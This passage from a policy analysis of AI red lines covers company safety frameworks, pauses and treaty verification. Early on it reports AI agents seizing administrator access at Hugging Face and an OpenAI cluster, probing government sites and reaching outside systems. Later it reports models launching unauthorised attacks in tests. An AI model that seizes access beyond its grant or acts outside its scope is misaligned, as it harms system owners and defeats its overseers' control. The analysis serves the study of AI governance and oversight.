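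The agents more clearly crossed the line on power seeking, if undue power means access beyond what people have granted. They obtained administrator rights at Hugging Face and, on 19 July, over a research cluster at OpenAI. No one has to estimate a loss to see that this went too far. The alert that exposed them was about an unusual use of credentials, which is the kind of evidence this definition would rely on.

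### The promises made in Seoul

Companies had set limits for themselves well before these incidents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to publish its plan for staying below those thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

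Unlike the Beijing statement two months earlier, the Seoul commitments contain both a line and a response. They make no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up. But each company sets its own line, tests its own models and decides whether it has crossed the line, and no government can penalise it for breaking the promise. OpenAI (2025) described its commitments as voluntary when it reported on its progress before the Paris summit. By 2025, according to METR, conditions for halting development had become common in the companies' safety policies. No frontier developer had yet announced that one of its models met such a condition.

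### Astra and the clause on halting

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force in 2026, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

For cyber, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote the response next to the threshold. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

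On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the decision to the previous night, after evaluations over the preceding few days. Detection had taken days, and publication followed within hours. OpenAI also acted while still unsure, much as the Venice scientists had wanted developers to do when a model neared a red line.

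OpenAI then paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, while the rest continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. By 18 August, many of the paused activities had not resumed, and the largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

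Four days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Its experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI announced the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, and the version for the general public refuses requests for them.

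Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the word "specified". The halt lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it can end the halt by completing a specification. OpenAI can fairly argue that it did more than that, since it isolated Astra's training more strictly and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. A stricter reader would reply that OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August, the company was still rewriting the framework while some of Astra's training continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

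OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February, so it had about six months to prepare before it could no longer rule out Critical. A rule that left less room for argument would have named the safeguards in advance and required someone outside OpenAI to confirm them. On 21 September, twenty governments asked for an institution that would convene states when a threshold is crossed. If it had already existed, its first case would have come three weeks before their request.

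OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards is mixed. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests from users who tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of July in a simulation with bait. With OpenAI's safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted systems outside its task in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But good behaviour on a test modelled on the last accident doesn't rule out a different one. In AISI's simulations, which also ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, Astra launched unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

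The threshold nevertheless changed what OpenAI did, and nobody had to know what a rival was building. This supports the idea that a line can bind a state's or company's own work without foreknowledge, but the support is weaker because OpenAI both set the line and decided when it had done enough.

### What the threshold missed

The models that attacked Hugging Face had not tripped the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. OpenAI's framework applies to frontier models that the company plans to release, but to only some important internal agents. During development, OpenAI chooses a version of a model to assess "if justified by our forecasts and threat models". A company that does not expect trouble from an experimental model may therefore have no reason to check whether the model has crossed a line.

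The July agents also worked as a group, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. A threshold based on tests of one agent at a time can underestimate what hundreds can do together. Regulators could ask developers to test groups of agents, though nobody knows how large the groups would need to be.

The framework's threshold for self-improvement could fail for a different reason. A model would be Critical if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped OpenAI produce a new generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. The response is again to halt. But when progress is five times as fast, the eight-month margin in the earlier illustration shrinks to about seven weeks, which would pass before there were several months of evidence. OpenAI calls the speed measure a lagging indicator. A government that wanted a tripwire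 would need to rely on the research scientist criterion, for which there is no agreed test.

### Pausing only from the front

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if a model became dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

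Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, and the company that had stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also thought that no single company could probably provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, without government help. When it wrote the first version in 2023, it had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules. Governments had moved more slowly than it expected, and tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous.

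Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders may learn more from these than from the earlier policy, but Anthropic does not specify in them what result will make it stop.

The argument is partly convincing. If a model's main danger is that criminals will misuse it, a pause achieves little when they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The argument is weaker when the danger is that Anthropic will lose control of its own model, since a competitor's progress does not make an escaped system safer.

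The condition also has the weakness of Karnofsky's escape clause, because Anthropic must now estimate its lead and can see only what its rivals choose to show. In July, the most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had no plans to release. A competitor that judged its lead by the products on sale would have missed it. A company that wants to continue also has a reason to believe its rivals have secret models when they don't.

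If every company adopted Anthropic's condition and everyone's estimates were right, it could still stop at most one of them, because only one developer can be well ahead of all the others. In a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners, it would stop nobody. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competitors, but a narrower one. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. To use the exception, OpenAI would need to detect something a rival has already done, while Anthropic needs a running estimate of a competition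 whose most important entrants may be secret.

### Pauses that no treaty required

The article's title turned out to be premature. Several pauses followed at both companies in the summer and autumn of 2026, and no international agreement required any of them.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI believes this kind of training, in which a model is rewarded for good results, had taught the July agents some of their bad habits. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's policy no longer promised to pause, but in its August account the company described a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments.

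OpenAI's next pause, in late September, was broader. After an agent in training reached the outside chatbot, the company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to the discovery that agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. Training resumed on 1 October, about a week later.

The week seems to have been useful. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in the services that still connected its training systems to the internet, and they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. METR and Redwood Research found several more. OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access from then on. This reduced how much it had to trust the models, and it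 resumed training without waiting until it could trust them.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, gives the model as an example of the company holding back a release when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which the Venice scientists had recommended two years earlier.

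Both companies made these decisions in response to internal events or test results. None of the decisions depended on intelligence about a rival, and both companies went ahead with them while competitors kept working. This suggests that fear of falling behind does not rule out a pause. But none of the main pauses in training is known to have lasted longer than several weeks, which a company can make up, so the events of 2026 did not test whether a leading developer would stop for a year.

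Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public but did not stop OpenAI's work on its successor. By 1 December, about nine weeks after the news that OpenAI was holding the model back, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the Zero Energy range in every attempt.

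## Verification: can a rival's crossing be seen?

The public knows about the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies announced them. A state that stops at a red line only if its rival does too cannot rely on announcements and must be able to check. Most plans for checking start with chips, which inspectors can count.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. To catch such a government, the study favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and satellite photographs rarely show which ones do. New cutting-edge chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could record each chip at the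 factory and track it to the building where it will run.

The simplest method needs no new technology. Each government declares its data centres and registers the chips inside. Foreign inspectors check a random sample of the chips against the register and install cameras so that nobody can move chips out between visits. Governments could begin within a year if they were willing to let the inspectors in. However, millions of unregistered chips have already been sold, and somebody would have to trace them.

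Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds must be fairly close by. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another computer in Singapore answer while the real chip ran elsewhere. According to the study, existing chips probably could not withstand such an attack, and a dependable system is an estimated two to four years away. It might be quicker to seal each existing chip in a box with a small secure processor, built so that the chip destroys itself if anyone tampers with the box. Developing this would take one or two years, and producing and fitting the boxes about another year.

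### Finding out what the chips are doing

A chip's location does not reveal whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out by reading the code, but they would also see the developer's most valuable secrets, so researchers have looked for methods that reveal less.

One option is to limit how fast chips can communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users need fast connections only within small groups. Inspectors could require a data centre to divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. This needs only ordinary networking equipment and cameras, so it could be ready within a year. However, it would hinder permitted work with images and video, and would fail if developers learned to train well over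 slow connections.

Measuring electricity use is less intrusive but easier to evade. Training a model and using it to answer questions draw power in different patterns, but a developer could disguise a training run by making it perhaps 20% slower, a delay a government could easily accept.

A third method is to check the developer's own records. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training, along with everything needed to repeat it. Inspectors then rerun a few short segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether they get the same result. If the developer can account for enough of its chips' time this way, too little remains for a secret training run.

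This accounting leaves some room for cheating. Computer scientists measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A dishonest developer could claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for something else. The study estimates that this method would take one to five years to put in place, and the hardest part may be building a data centre that both Washington and Beijing trust.

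If the red line concerns a capability, inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one the developer uses. A chip can run a model in a protected area and produce a digital fingerprint of it, and matching fingerprints show that the two models are the same. This technique is one to four years away. It can't rule out a better model in another building, and all the limits of the tests still apply.

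Verifying a behaviour line requires watching every running copy of a model, so the most promising approach is to keep the model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres. That would be impossible if the developer had already published the weights.

Staff interviews, whistleblower protections and ordinary espionage are ready to use now. They are also the only methods that can reveal a project whose chips nobody has found.

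### Why the draft treaty stops so early

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine most of these methods in a draft treaty. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and Aaron Scher also co-wrote the verification study. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its triggers are amounts of computation:

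- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is prohibited.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Training with less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is prohibited above 10²³ FLOP.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few private individuals. That many chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

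The prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level developers have already exceeded. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The slack in the accounting example above is half of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is five times the limit.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computation because a developer can calculate it before training starts, so inspectors can refuse permission before a dangerous model exists. If inspectors waited until after training, they would also have to control every use of the model, which is much harder than preventing one training run. A low limit also allows for new methods that need less computation, since the amount needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year.

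The treaty leaves a large margin for the timing condition by setting its limit well short of the danger. Nobody knows how large the margin is, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take.

The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore do not have to establish the work's purpose, which was very difficult to do with Soviet biological research.

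Limits on computation alone would let models keep improving through better methods, so the treaty restricts research too. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue. An international technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on the body's list.

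### Two rivals

A state might keep to these limits while two rivals secretly break them. One, the data-centre rival, trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, on 100,000 H100s at a site everyone knows about. The other, the algorithm rival, has found a method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computation. It uses 100 H100s in an ordinary office building and stays just under 10²⁴ FLOP.

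A tenfold saving is large but plausible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. At 2025 prices, the algorithm rival's chips would cost about $3 million. If they needed as much power per chip as the 130-megawatt cluster described earlier, they would draw about 130 kilowatts. The run would take 117 days.

The algorithm rival stays under the main limit but still breaks the treaty, because it has not declared its chips, obtained approval or used a permitted technique, and this breach is hard to detect.

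| Mechanism | Ready | Data-centre rival | Algorithm rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Within a year | Show the site, but not what it is running | Miss it |
| Inspectors and cameras | Within a year | Can catch the run if they are there continuously | Have no site to visit unless someone supplies an address |
| Limits on communication between chips | Within a year | Prevent an efficient run | Do not help, since 100 chips fit inside one pod |
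| Repeating parts of declared training | 1–5 years | Leaves a large gap in the accounts | Covers only declared chips |
| Chip registers and sales records | Within a year | Confirm how many chips are there | May help if the chips were bought openly |
| Interviews | Within a year | Can draw on a large staff | Help only if inspectors know whom to ask |
| Whistleblowers | Within a year | Are likely, because many people would know | Offer the best chance, but may take years |

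Even the data-centre rival is easy to catch only if someone is already watching. Its run on 100,000 chips takes about 28 hours, so monthly inspections would probably miss it. Under the treaty, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the governing council's decision to send them, but the run might be nearly over by then. The treaty therefore calls for continuous monitoring at declared sites.

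The algorithm rival may not even need a secret building. A hundred chips are 0.1% of a data centre with 100,000, and the accounts of such a large site would probably not be accurate enough to show that they were missing.

Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful for finding clusters as small as 16 H100s, and satellites as of little use below about 1,000. But they also say clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A register that covered 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would still leave out 20,200, enough for about 200 clusters of 100 chips. Smugglers may also have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, which would be missing even from honest sales records.

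### Lower thresholds

The simplest reply is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years to prevent the same capability. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in nine days. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Soon after, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

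The treaty prohibits research on better methods largely to avoid this outcome. If the ban worked, the thresholds could stay roughly where they were. The technical body would also test models trained with its approval to find out whether they were gaining more from the same computation. Its director could immediately lower a threshold for thirty days.

But those tests show only the progress of developers who obey the rules, so they would give the director no reason to lower anything while the rival with the algorithm kept its method secret.

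### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Evaluators inside a laboratory can see things that chip registers don't record. The draft treaty would let the United States and China place auditors in each other's high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. An auditor who saw a small model suddenly match a much larger one would have good reason to suspect a new method, even if the laboratory had bought no new chips.

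The investigations of 2026 suggest that access for auditors would be difficult to negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted what outside investigators could publish or examine, even though the investigators were Americans they had invited. The companies would presumably show less to auditors from China, and a Chinese laboratory would be at least as careful with Americans. A state also cannot place an auditor in a laboratory it has never heard of.

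An employee of the secret laboratory could tell the state where to look. The treaty would prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking, and offer them and their families asylum. These protections are stronger than anything in the nuclear treaties, although the promise not to retaliate would mean little from a government already breaking the treaty.

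A project is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the secret has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. In the earlier example, the honest state had four months to catch a cheat. If 500 people know the secret, the chance that at least one reports it in that time is about 97%. If only 20 know, it is about 13%. The data-centre rival probably could not keep its secret for four months, but the algorithm rival probably could.

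Twenty people may be too few for a frontier project today. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that a few hundred are critical. Needing this many people makes a project easier to detect, because a state can notice when well-known researchers change jobs or disappear from public life. But the number needed could fall as AI systems take over more of the research, leaving fewer people to track and fewer who might defect and reveal the project.

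### Intelligence and the right to inspect

In the draft treaty, spies and satellites complement the inspectors. Each side would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its sites from them, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. An intelligence service might intercept a message about an undeclared cluster, and inspectors could then visit it.

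However, the rules for these visits require an executive council to agree by consensus to any challenge inspection, meaning one at a suspected site. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself, which is a serious flaw. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An AI treaty between two suspicious rivals would need a similar rule.

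The other side could learn something from a veto, but the refusing state might be protecting an unrelated weapons programme at the same site. The treaty also allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive facilities. This concession may be necessary to get armies to agree, but it weakens inspection where a government could most easily hide a project.

### Too intrusive, or too weak

The easiest objection to the plan is that it is intrusive. Foreign officials would interview researchers about their work, and governments would monitor where those researchers worked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of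 it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away will find this much less persuasive, since the surveillance would start at once.

In the United States, a ban on research would also raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated free speech. An AI ban would cover knowledge that far more people already have.

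The opposite complaint is that monitoring would achieve little because nobody could punish a great power for cheating. The draft treaty allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, and it forbids states to treat a justified strike as aggression. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would honour that promise after a strike on its own territory. Its drafters doubt that the political will for an agreement exists yet.

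Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. He also notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Under Finke's assumption, better detection would do less than its supporters hope. But an honest state that detected cheating could still stop restraining itself, and the prospect of losing that restraint would penalise a rival without missile strikes.

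### How the agreement would end

States will be more willing to accept such limits if they know how to leave. The draft treaty has no end date. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters. It would still face the threat of force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

Finke proposes an easier exit. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising them. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If states could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified when its purpose would have been achieved.

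A fixed end date lets developers spend the last year of the limits buying chips and preparing a huge training run. Conditions based on safety suit the purpose better but are harder to judge. For example, if the limits could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits in place could stage an incident.

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that starts building a data centre large enough to catch up. Developers have built a frontier facility in only about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories bound while the outsider overtook them.

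This clause makes the agreement depend partly on strategic warning. To invoke the clause in time, a state has to notice the outsider's new data centre before it is finished. The building would at least be visible from above. If the outsider had a better algorithm instead, the signatories might not learn that they had a reason to leave.

Notice of withdrawal gives rivals a useful warning, but a state that intends to cheat will stay in the agreement and say nothing.

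Finke's main proposal, like the draft treaty, limits computation. He thinks states might one day limit capabilities directly, for instance by banning systems that can replicate autonomously. Such limits would not need to rise over time, because they would be defined by the danger itself. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that a determined cheat could not get around.

### What a state still has to know

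To rely on a reciprocal red line, a state needs a nearly complete count of the rival's chips and regular evidence of what its large clusters are doing. If the rival cooperates, inspectors can provide both, and some of this work could begin within a year.

The state also has to know how much its rival can do with those chips, which depends on the rival's algorithms. Learning of a better algorithm before the rival uses it would be strategic warning in the full sense, and none of the mechanisms can guarantee that. If the state learns of the algorithm only afterwards, from a defector or from the finished model, the remaining margin may be too short.

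A state can accept a reciprocal limit on very large training runs if it would have time to recover after discovering a rival's small secret project. If one undetected project could give the rival a decisive advantage, the state would need either much more access to the rival's laboratories or defences that work even if the rival cheats.
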